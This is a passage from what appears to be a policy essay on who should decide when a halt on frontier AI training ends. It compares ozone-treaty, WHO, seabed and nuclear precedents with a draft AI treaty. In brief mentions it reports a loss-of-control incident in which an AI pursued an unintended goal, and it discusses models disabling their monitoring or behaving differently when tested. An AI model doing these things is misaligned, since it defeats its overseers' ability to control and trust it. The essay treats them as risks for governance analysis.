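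The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 18* (2006) reports that the argument continued in New Delhi, where the US delegation said the committee had exceeded its mandate by substituting its own judgment for that of the countries making requests. Some delegations said the committee was only advisory, so the parties could question its numbers, while others replied that they were in no position to do so. This confusion arose partly because the criteria let the requesting country determine that a use was critical, but the parties had also told the committee to check whether each request met the criteria.

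Every country that challenged the committee's recommendation got more gas than the committee had advised for at least some uses. Some increases corrected the committee's technical errors or reflected new information, so governments weren't always wrong to depart from the advice. But at least some of the additional gas came from bargaining to reach agreement.

The governments that were parties insisted on deciding for themselves, but they also let the experts settle a small question when the evidence wasn't yet in. The committee could not assess Australia's request for rice in 2008. The parties granted most of it anyway, but made the last 1.8 tonnes conditional on what the panel recommended the following year.

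Governments repeatedly allowed more methyl bromide than their advisers recommended, but over two decades they still came close to eliminating the uses they had exempted from the ban. Countries requested 18,700 tonnes of exemptions for 2005 and only 2.85 tonnes for 2025, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). Actual use may have fallen somewhat more slowly, since some growers were using up old stocks.

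### Why advice was enough for ozone

Expert advice worked under the Montreal Protocol partly because it was affordable to follow. Within a few years of the protocol, companies developed substitutes for most uses of CFCs, the refrigerator and spray-can gases that did most of the damage to the ozone layer. Methyl bromide users could switch to other fumigants or to plants grafted onto resistant roots. Donors had pledged $2.1 billion by 2005 to a fund that helped developing countries. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute. Companies can build narrower systems for tasks such as designing drugs, but a government that expects general-purpose AI to transform its economy or its army won't regard them as equivalent.

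Scientists also used satellites and ground stations to track both the ozone layer and the gases that destroyed it, so anyone could check whether the panels' forecasts were right. An AI panel would have much less evidence of this kind to cite if a government rejected its advice.

AI is more like the ozone case in its number of producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. A few companies train the most capable AI models, and they depend on a small number of chipmakers. This makes any limit easier to enforce, whether experts or governments set it. But a country that cheats on an AI limit might gain a lasting military advantage, whereas using more of the fumigant methyl bromide meant cheaper strawberries.

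Compromise was also less risky for ozone than it could be for AI. Half as much gas does roughly half as much damage, and methyl bromide lasts less than a year in the atmosphere on average, so an overly generous exemption did limited harm and the parties could correct it the next year. Suppose an AI panel advised keeping the limit at 10^24 operations, one government wanted 10^25, and they settled on 3 × 10^24. If a dangerous ability first appeared at 2 × 10^24, the compromise would not avert any of the danger.

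For AI, then, the ozone record supports expert advice on small, reversible steps much better than on a single large one.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

An international panel already advises governments on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the Secretary-General chose the 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

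Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The General Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and Russia voted in favor. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel a significant overreach. Ukraine supported the panel but suspected that the expert Russia had nominated had a conflict of interest.

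The American vote against a panel with no power suggests that the United States would hardly accept one that could decide when its companies may train AI. But the vote also somewhat weakens the claim that states will join an advisory arrangement more readily, because the panel's lack of power did not win American support.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warns that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, a problem that any resumption panel would face. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the panel's co-chair, added that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's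 *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with a brief on the Hugging Face breach, two months after OpenAI disclosed it. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a goal the developers didn't intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but refused to treat that uncertainty as reassurance. No government or UN office had to approve the text. If its findings had taken legal effect, the panel would probably have found it harder to publish something so blunt so quickly.

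The General Assembly kept the panel's powers narrow. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe the risks of resuming training but can't recommend that governments resume or wait. Its role is smaller than that of the ozone technology panel, which recommends amounts down to the kilogram. The AI panel is also barred from dealing with military AI, although military advantage is one of the main reasons a state might want to end a halt early. It assesses existing research and has no right to enter a laboratory or test a company's unreleased models. The General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027.

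## The case for dividing the decision between experts, officials and governments

If experts have the final say over a halt, they can overrule a government on something it considers vital to its security, so governments may refuse to sign. If experts only advise, governments can ignore them. Dividing the decision is meant to avoid both problems by giving experts the powers that require speed or technical knowledge and leaving governments a way to overrule them.

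The best argument for dividing the decision is that restarting too early could do permanent harm, while restarting too late only delays the benefits. It therefore makes sense to let one party stop training quickly and alone, but to require wider agreement to restart it. Experts who watch the test results every day will usually notice a danger before governments can agree on a response.

Requiring two approvals also catches errors. Suppose that when a restart would be unsafe, a panel wrongly approves it 10% of the time and governments wrongly approve it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve an unsafe restart with probability

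0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03,

or 3% of the time. The price is delay. If the panel recognizes a safe restart 90% of the time and governments do so 80% of the time, both approve only 72% of safe restarts, and the rule blocks the other 28%. The protection also disappears if governments simply copy the panel, because they then repeat its mistakes and the 3% goes back up to 10%.

How well dividing the decision works depends on who holds which power. The World Health Organization lets an official decide after hearing experts. A draft treaty on AI gives the head of a technical body an emergency power that lapses unless governments confirm it. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor, lets an expert recommendation stand unless a large majority of governments rejects it.

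### An official who decides after hearing experts

WHO can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" under the International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has joined. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024) defines such an emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

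WHO's Director-General, whom the member states elect, decides whether to declare an emergency. For each outbreak, the Director-General picks an Emergency Committee from a roster of experts and asks it whether the event meets the definition. (The committee for the 2009 influenza pandemic later drew criticism over its members' ties to drug companies.) The Director-General must weigh the committee's opinion along with the information from countries, the legal criteria, the scientific evidence, and the risks to health and international traffic. The country where the outbreak began can object but can't block a declaration. The Director-General ends an emergency by the same procedure.

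A declaration has modest legal effects. It gives the Director-General decision-making powers that are not available at other times (Villarreal 2022). The main one is the power to issue temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as "non-binding advice", on matters such as vaccination and travel. These expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A government that goes further, for example by closing its border, must give WHO its reasons, but WHO can't make it reopen the border. Even so, the United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the regulations on grounds of sovereignty.

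The 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, showed that the Director-General can decide against the committee's advice. In June, when countries had reported 3,040 cases, the committee advised against declaring an emergency, with eleven members against it and three in favor. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed this advice, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). A month later there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. When the committee met again on July 21, nine members were against a declaration and six were in favor. Tedros declared an emergency two days later.

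Tedros was the first Director-General to declare an emergency without the committee's recommendation since the regulations took their modern form in 2005. He said at the press conference (WHO, 2022) that the committee had only compared positions and had not formally voted, since its role was to advise. He said he had acted as a "tie-breaker" because it had reached no consensus, although the split was nine to six rather than a tie. Mike Ryan, who ran WHO's emergencies program, said that Tedros was not going against the committee, because it had not agreed on anything. By that reasoning, an official may choose whenever the experts are divided, and AI researchers would probably be divided over any decision to resume training.

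The committee's report (WHO, 2022) helps explain why an official might reasonably make the final decision. Members who opposed a declaration thought the disease was mostly mild and saw early signs that cases were leveling off in some countries. They also feared that a declaration would increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, who were the most affected. Members in favor thought that the outbreak met the legal definition and was probably larger than reported, and that a declaration would attract money and political attention. The disagreement was partly about how the public and governments would react, and virologists have no special authority on that.

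Tedros ended the emergency on May 11, 2023, and issued further recommendations the same day, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* page. This approach would be a sensible model for AI, since training could resume while extra monitoring continued. In August 2024, after a new strain had spread in Central Africa, he declared a second mpox emergency. He ended that one on September 5, 2025, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* page. WHO could risk ending the first emergency while the virus was still circulating because it could declare another. An official who ended an AI halt could also reimpose it, but could not recall the models developers had trained in the meantime.

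The polio emergency shows the opposite risk, that a temporary measure becomes permanent. WHO declared it in May 2014, and it was still in force eleven years later. The polio committee had issued its 32nd statement by June 2022 (WHO, *Statements*), although countries had reported only six cases of wild polio in all of 2021. WHO has given a serious reason for continuing, that the virus could spread again and undo decades of work toward eradicating it. But the regulations say that temporary recommendations may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after a declaration, and WHO has kept renewing the ones for polio anyway. An expiry date in a halt treaty would give little protection if the official it was meant to restrain could keep extending the halt.

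### An emergency power that lapses after 30 days

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a later version of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only by consensus.

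Below the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would track AI chips, monitor training and test new models. If a model in training showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause until it judged that training could safely continue. It would therefore make small decisions about resuming training, although either Council member could veto them.

The Council would appoint the technical body's head for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the head without proving misconduct. The Council's members would also fund the body. This is weak independence by central bank standards. But because the Council needs consensus to act, neither the United States nor China could dismiss the head without the other's agreement, so the head could risk offending one of them at a time.

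The head's most important power is for emergencies. If inaction would pose a security risk, the head could immediately change the training limits and the rules on chip clusters and restricted research. The change would last 30 days unless the Council approved it, and either country could refuse approval.

The draft doesn't say that the head may only tighten the limits. It refers to "changes", and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement refers to "emergency updates". The condition about security risk suggests tightening, such as a cut from 10^24 operations to 3 × 10^23 after a small model turned out to have a dangerous ability. But the head could also raise the limit, arguing that inaction was risky because a country outside the agreement was about to build something more powerful. At the speed assumed earlier for one advanced chip, 10,000 chips perform 10^25 operations in about 29 days, so a developer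 with its hardware ready could finish a run ten times larger than the old limit before the increase expired after 30 days.

Other parts of the draft make this unlikely. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, though the draft doesn't specify whether a veto would take effect during the 30 days. American and Chinese inspectors must also give written approval for every run above 10^22 operations, after a review of its code and data, so either country could block a run. Still, adding a sentence that allowed emergency changes only to make the rules stricter would remove the doubt.

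The head's power to tighten the limits is weaker than it looks, because either country can end a cut after 30 days by withholding its approval. Suppose the head lowers the limit to 3 × 10^23 and the evidence of danger holds up, but one of the two countries has a company that wants to train a larger model. That country can withhold its approval on day 31, and the limit returns to 10^24. The treaty could instead let an emergency cut stand until both countries agreed to lift it. A single government could then no longer reverse the cut, although this might give the technical body more power than the two countries would like.

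The draft is also inconsistent about ordinary changes to the limits. One article lets the technical body modify them subject to a veto, which implies that a higher limit would stand if neither country objected. Another article says the technical body "proposes" changes, and the commentary says relaxing the limits requires a consensus of the Council. Under that rule, the old limit would stand if the two countries did nothing. A real treaty would have to choose between the two rules.

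### Does the draft treaty have an exit plan?

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, would have to be a strong field with a record of solving problems over several years. Experts would have to agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work. The world would also need strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI, and a globally monitored project to develop it cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

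The paper makes these suggestions in its discussion, not in the treaty's articles. The articles give the agreement unlimited duration, have its members review it every three years, and allow the Council to amend it by consensus. In practice, the United States and China could agree to end the halt at any time, even if the technical body disagreed, and neither country would ever be required to agree to end it.

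Critics who favor slower, closely supervised development say that the draft has no real exit plan. They would rather keep training models up to the most capable level that people can confidently control, and use those models to speed up safety research. They also worry that the draft's restrictions on AI research would slow the work that could justify ending the halt. Defenders reply that the draft creates an institution that can change the limits and judge developers' evidence of safety when there is some. They think detailed conditions written now would be guesses, and that people who know more should decide later.

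As the defenders say, the draft contains a procedure for ending the halt, but it sets no standard that a country could cite if the other refused to end it. A country that doubts its rival's good faith will want such a standard before it signs. The paper lays out six stages for reaching and then leaving the halt, but it has only one sentence on the last stage, building superintelligence safely.

### A recommendation that stands unless rejected

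The International Seabed Authority oversees mining beyond national waters under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company or state that wants to explore or mine an area submits a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission, whose members are experts that governments nominate and elect, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the Authority's Council of 36 member states.

If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. That majority must include more than half of the votes in each of the Council's chambers, which are groups of countries with similar interests, such as large consumers of the minerals or major investors in seabed mining. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

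If all 36 members vote, a rejection needs at least 24 votes, and sometimes many more. Three of the chambers have only four members each, and if two countries in one of them support a plan, the other 34 members of the Council can't reject it.

The rule favors approval because the Commission's advice has less force when it opposes a plan. The Council may still approve the plan under its ordinary voting rules. Governments adopted this arrangement in 1994, when they revised the convention's mining rules to win over industrial countries, which had feared that a political majority would turn away qualified companies. By 2025 the Authority had approved about 30 contracts for exploration, and the Council had not rejected any plan that the Commission supported.

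A similar rule for AI would prevent a deadlocked council from prolonging a halt forever. But the seabed rule was written to protect investors from unjustified refusals, whereas a halt is mainly meant to prevent unjustified approvals. A mistaken exploration contract affects one area of the seabed, and the Authority can learn from it before approving the next.

The seabed rule also depends on membership, because a voting rule that makes objections difficult does not bind a powerful country that stays outside the convention. The United States helped negotiate the 1994 changes but never joined, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

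### When the experts say yes and one great power says no

Suppose an expert body finds that developers have met the relaxation condition and supports raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 operations, but only one of the United States and China agrees. The table shows what would happen under each arrangement if its rules applied to a halt, and if the positions were reversed.

| Arrangement | Experts say yes, one great power says no | Experts say no, one great power says yes |
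|---|---|---|
| An official decides, as at WHO | The official chooses | The official chooses |
| The draft AI treaty | The halt continues | The halt continues unless the other power also wants to end it |
| The seabed rule | The limit rises unless two-thirds of governments, with majorities in every chamber, reject it | The halt continues unless enough governments vote to end it |

If an official makes the decision, no great power can veto it. The main objection is that so much would depend on one person. Governments tolerate this at the WHO because the Director-General's recommendations don't bind them. If an official could legally end an AI halt, the United States and China would each treat the appointment as the real decision and might never agree on a candidate. Anyone appointed would face intense pressure from both.

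Under the draft treaty, either great power can keep the halt in place by refusing to end it, and its reasons need not have anything to do with safety. A country that was behind in AI might refuse only because its rival would gain more from resuming. The veto would make both powers more willing to sign, but a state that wanted to resume would have given up its freedom to do so without any assurance that the halt would end when the danger did.

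Under the seabed rule, the experts prevail unless the objecting power persuades most other governments to join it. The objection to giving experts this nearly binding authority is that a great power wouldn't accept it. A government that believed a restart would endanger its population or give its rival a permanent military lead would be unlikely to back down after losing a vote. It would more likely leave the treaty or threaten to use force.

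Under the most promising combination, an expert finding of "not yet safe" would stand unless a large majority of governments, including both great powers, rejected it. A finding of "safe" would only allow governments to vote on resuming, and both great powers would have to agree. Experts could block a reckless restart, and neither great power would have to accept a restart it considered dangerous.

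This combination would still let either great power prolong the halt indefinitely, and the other could escape the halt only by leaving the treaty. Under the draft treaty, a country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. These terms would discourage a country from leaving to race ahead, but they would equally deter one with good evidence that the danger had passed.

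## Whether "safe to resume" is a technical or a political judgment

Every plan to divide the decision between experts and governments assumes that someone can tell which part belongs to the experts. Judging that training is "safe to resume" combines an estimate of the risk with a willingness to accept it. Even an engineer who calls a bridge safe means that its chance of collapse is below a level somebody chose. People can therefore agree on how large the risk is and still disagree about whether to accept it.

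### What experts have to estimate

Before training resumes, someone has to estimate what the next models will be able to do, how reliably safeguards will contain them, and how likely serious harm is if the safeguards fail. People who consider the judgment technical point out that amateurs would get much of this wrong. Suppose evaluators run 30,000 tests and a model never tries to disable its monitoring. If it really did so once in every 10,000 tests, the chance of seeing no attempts would be

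(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05,

so the evaluators can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. To support a claim of one in a million, they would need about three million tests.

Judging several safeguards together also takes expertise. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If the same trick defeats all of them, they fail together 1% of the time. A parliament can't settle by a vote which figure is closer to the truth, and a government that wants to resume training has an incentive to believe the lower one. But even a perfect estimate doesn't settle whether one in a million is low enough.

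### One estimate, two decisions

Somebody must still choose how much risk is acceptable, who will bear it, and what they should get in return. Suppose two states accept an expert body's finding that resuming training carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. Both value the benefit at 1, but one puts the loss from a catastrophe at 50 and the other at 200:

- with a loss of 50, 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so that state would resume;
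- with a loss of 200, 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1, so that state would not.

The two states' break-even risks are 2% and 0.5%. The more cautious state may simply care more about future generations. Neither has misread the evidence or let an election sway its decision. Further testing would lead them to agree only if it moved the estimated risk below 0.5% or above 2%.

States can also disagree because they expect different shares of the benefit. Suppose both put the loss at 50, but one state hosts the AI companies and expects a benefit of 1.8, while the other expects 0.2. The host would accept a risk of up to 3.6%, and the other state only 0.4%. If the host promised the other state 0.8 of its 1.8, both would accept up to 2%. No test could settle this disagreement, but governments could settle it with a bargain like this, which a panel of scientists has no power to make.

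### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Science may not be able to provide the estimate itself. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduced the term "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that it can't answer. For example, experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems of X-rays, close to the yearly dose regulators then allowed, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. To confirm this directly with 95% confidence, researchers would have needed about eight billion mice.

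Weinberg's other main example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers combined the failure rates of individual parts to estimate risks such as one accident per reactor in ten million years. Checking this would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with only one accident expected in that time. Nor could anyone prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. The probability of an AI catastrophe is at least as hard to check, because nobody can release a new model into many copies of the world and count the disasters, and there is no complete list of the ways one could happen.

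Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, replied in a letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, that Weinberg had mixed up questions science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet. The distinction matters for a halt because one purpose of a halt is to give researchers time to answer the second kind. Research can't determine how much danger one generation may accept on behalf of the next, but better methods of inspecting a model's inner workings might one day let researchers tell whether it has a hidden goal.

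Weinberg would have left scientific questions to scientists and questions of value to politics. For trans-scientific questions he favored adversary hearings, such as those where opponents of a nuclear plant could question its backers before a licensing board. Critics at such hearings can press experts to admit where their knowledge ends, which he considered a crucial part of an expert's job. He also credited public debate with some of the extra safety equipment on American reactors. Soviet engineers, who faced no such debate, had built pressurized-water reactors without containment shells until shortly before he wrote. A resumption panel could similarly let critics question developers at hearings before it reached a finding.

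### Assessing a risk and managing it

The US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book, gave regulators terms for this division. Risk assessment uses the available facts to work out what harm a hazard may do. Risk management weighs the possible responses in light of that assessment and of economic, social and political concerns. For a chemical, assessors ask whether it causes a disease, how the risk changes with the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and how large the overall risk is. Managers then decide whether to ban it.

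The Red Book recommends that regulators clearly distinguish risk assessment from risk management in their reasoning and written reports, but it advises against moving assessment to a separate organization. Its committee found that assessors and managers still needed to talk to each other, and that a separate organization would be slower to provide what regulators needed. It also found that the basic problem was a lack of data, which no reorganization would fix. This is a useful caution for AI, but the committee was writing about agencies of a single government. States that distrust one another's scientists have a reason for a separate body that American regulators did not have.

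The committee also recognized that assessment involves policy choices, because assessors have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in 10% of animals at a dose of 1,000 units, and people are exposed to one unit. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the risk to people is one in 10,000. If it falls with the square of the dose, the risk is one in ten million. No affordable experiment can show which is right. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency used default assumptions unless someone produced adequate evidence against them.

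An AI panel would need default assumptions too. If it had tested models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 operations, it would have to assume something about how abilities grow to predict the behavior of a model trained with 10^25. It might assume a smooth trend or allow for a sudden jump, and that choice could determine its verdict.

### Jasanoff's objection

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics at Harvard, has long argued that nobody can separate the two tasks cleanly. In *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science* (1987), she examined disputes over cancer-causing chemicals. Scientists, officials and interest groups each drew the line between science and policy where it suited them, because calling a question scientific gives scientists the right to answer it. The American delegation did the same in the methyl bromide dispute when it said that the ozone treaty's experts had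 exceeded their mandate. It was claiming that how fast farmers could change their methods was a question for governments.

Even the choice of what to measure involves values. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who served on the Red Book committee, called defining risk "an exercise in power" in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999). A panel that counts only human extinction as a catastrophe will report a lower risk than one that also counts the permanent loss of democratic government. Salvaggio (2026) makes a similar criticism of the UN's scientific panel on AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. The panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build them, and he thinks this seemingly neutral wording will lead policymakers to overlook developers' responsibility.

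The two-state example may therefore be too optimistic in assuming that both states accept the same estimate. Jasanoff (2002), in *Citizens at Risk*, noted that citizens, experts and policymakers disagree about how severe technology's risks are even in very similar Western societies, and the United States and China are much less alike.

Jasanoff is right that no government can hand experts a purely factual question, but estimating a danger is still different from accepting it. Governments could agree in advance on what counts as a catastrophe and on the main default assumptions. The panel could then report, for example, that the risk of catastrophe is 0.3% if abilities grow smoothly and 2% if they may jump. Governments would still have to decide how cautious to be, but they could see how much of the disagreement came from the assumption about how abilities grow.

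### Nuclear safety goals

A common reply to the political view is that governments can set the acceptable level of risk in advance and ask experts only whether developers have met it, much as a government sets an inflation target for its central bank. Nuclear regulators have tried this with numerical risk levels.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted numerical goals for the safety of power plants. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. A similar goal covered deaths from cancer. Other accidents killed about five in every 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit for prompt deaths came to

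0.001 × 5 × 10^-4 = 5 × 10^-7,

or one in two million a year. Comparing the risk with dangers people already lived with made the number easier to defend. But Congress never voted on it. The law asked only for "adequate protection" of the public, and commissioners whom the president had appointed chose the figure, after inviting public comment and trying the goals out for two years.

Deaths this rare are almost impossible to count, so the commission's staff also use a substitute that engineers can calculate, the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core, which should be less than about one in 10,000 a year. The goals guide the commission's decisions but are not legal limits on individual plants.

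The calculations behind such goals have a mixed record. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that each reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance per year of a core melting. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. But the study had identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both contributed to that accident.

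By the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so, and at least five cores had melted, roughly one every 2,900 years of operation. This record is a reason to be suspicious of very small calculated risks, though it doesn't show that US plants miss their goal, because it includes Soviet and Japanese reactors, to which the American goals never applied.

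AI risk would be much harder to calculate than nuclear risk. Nuclear engineers had failure statistics for pumps and valves, and they understood what happens to a core without cooling. Unlike a pump, an AI model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. If governments applied the nuclear limit to an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, they could accept a risk of only one in two million a year. This is 20,000 times lower than 1%, and no existing method could show that a developer had met it.

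Governments could choose conditions that experts can measure, such as a failure rate in specified tests. This would keep the experts' task narrow, but someone would still have to decide whether passing those tests made a catastrophe unlikely enough. That decision can't be made entirely in advance, because the acceptable risk depends on how much benefit more advanced AI would offer at the time. If a deadly pandemic broke out and more advanced AI could help to stop it, the benefit might triple, which would raise the highest risk worth taking from, say, 1% to 3%. A panel bound by the 1% limit would have to refuse to resume training at a risk of 2%, even if nearly everyone now wanted to resume.

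### Scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in"

If accepting the risk is a political choice, the public has a claim to take part in it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", so neither scientists nor the public could end it alone. The two conditions roughly match the distinction between assessing a risk and accepting it.

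One argument for the public condition is that otherwise someone will make the choice without consulting the public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The same objection applies to a resumption panel, whose members would also be unelected.

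It is less clear how to tell when the public has agreed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a US poll in which 64% said developers shouldn't build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, took this to mean that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but people can want regulation and still want their country to develop it first.

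Later polls lean in the same direction, but their results vary widely. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll used different wording. If a treaty defined "strong buy-in" as 60% support, whoever wrote the question might determine whether that threshold was met. Most respondents would also have had little reason to think about the difference between a 0.5% risk and a 2% risk.

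### A citizens' assembly chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is meant to find out what people would think if they had time to study a question. Organizers typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households. They then hold a second lottery among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members hear from experts and advocates, discuss the evidence in small groups and vote on recommendations. They don't have to win elections, and lobbyists can't know in advance who the members will be. But a small group can differ from the public by chance. If half the population holds a view, the share in a random group of 100 will usually fall between 40% and 60%.

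*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. They proposed an earlier version with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023).

Their argument compares the AI race to the stag hunt in game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, which feeds everyone, but if one stops trusting the others and chases a hare instead, the stag escapes. Companies and countries, they argue, would likewise prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead, but race because they expect others to. Each side needs a way to verify what the others are doing and an observer whom all sides trust. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own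 risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival government.

This argument works only if governments prefer the shared slowdown. A government that expects the winner of the race to dominate the world would rather win, and a trusted witness wouldn't change that.

Past citizens' assemblies have influenced governments mainly when those governments had already promised to respond. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalizing abortion, and the following year 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. But in 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care based on another assembly's work, after the government had changed the wording. In France, 150 citizens drew up 149 climate proposals in 2019 and 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter" but dropped or weakened many, and the members later rated the government's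 response 3.3 out of 10 on average. A global assembly of 100 people presented a declaration at the 2021 UN climate conference, where negotiators had no duty to answer it.

Critics doubt that ordinary people are competent to judge frontier AI. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) responds by proposing a limited role for an assembly. The assembly would say how much risk society is prepared to bear, and later review whether institutions had respected that judgment. Specialists would diagnose technical problems, because doing so can require speed and secret information. In the two-state example, an assembly could choose between limits of 0.5% and 2% without judging whether the estimate of 1% was right. Its members would still depend on experts to explain what was at stake, so whoever chose those experts could influence the outcome.

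Speed is a smaller problem for ending a halt than for most AI policy. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), fears that a full global process would take too long, so she proposes starting with an online consultation run by AI models, which could produce a draft within months. Live online discussions would follow, and then in-person assemblies. She acknowledges that the users of a few chatbots may not represent humanity, and that the models' own values could distort the result. A halt lasting several years would leave time to go straight to the slower, more trustworthy methods.

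An assembly's lack of authority is harder to overcome. If a global assembly of 100 people matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. The US government voted against a UN panel that could only write reports, so it is very unlikely to let this group decide when American companies may train AI. Landemore herself expects the principles from her process to bind states only through reputation and political pressure, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. Voters couldn't remove members who made a bad choice, and the assembly would probably have disbanded long before anyone knew the result.

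National assemblies would have a better chance. Each could advise its own government on how much risk to accept, and the governments could negotiate a common limit. If the two states in the example refused to exceed their own limits, the treaty would have to set the limit at 0.5%. The state willing to accept 2% might agree to this in exchange for something else it wanted. But the Chinese government restricts public criticism of its policies, so other states might doubt that members of an assembly there had spoken freely.

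## How a panel can reach a verdict when AI researchers disagree

If governments agreed to accept a risk of up to 2%, for example, they would still need someone to tell them whether resuming training was more dangerous than that. AI researchers give very different answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who considers it effectively zero. Putting both men on a panel wouldn't by itself produce an estimate that either would accept.

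### How far apart researchers are

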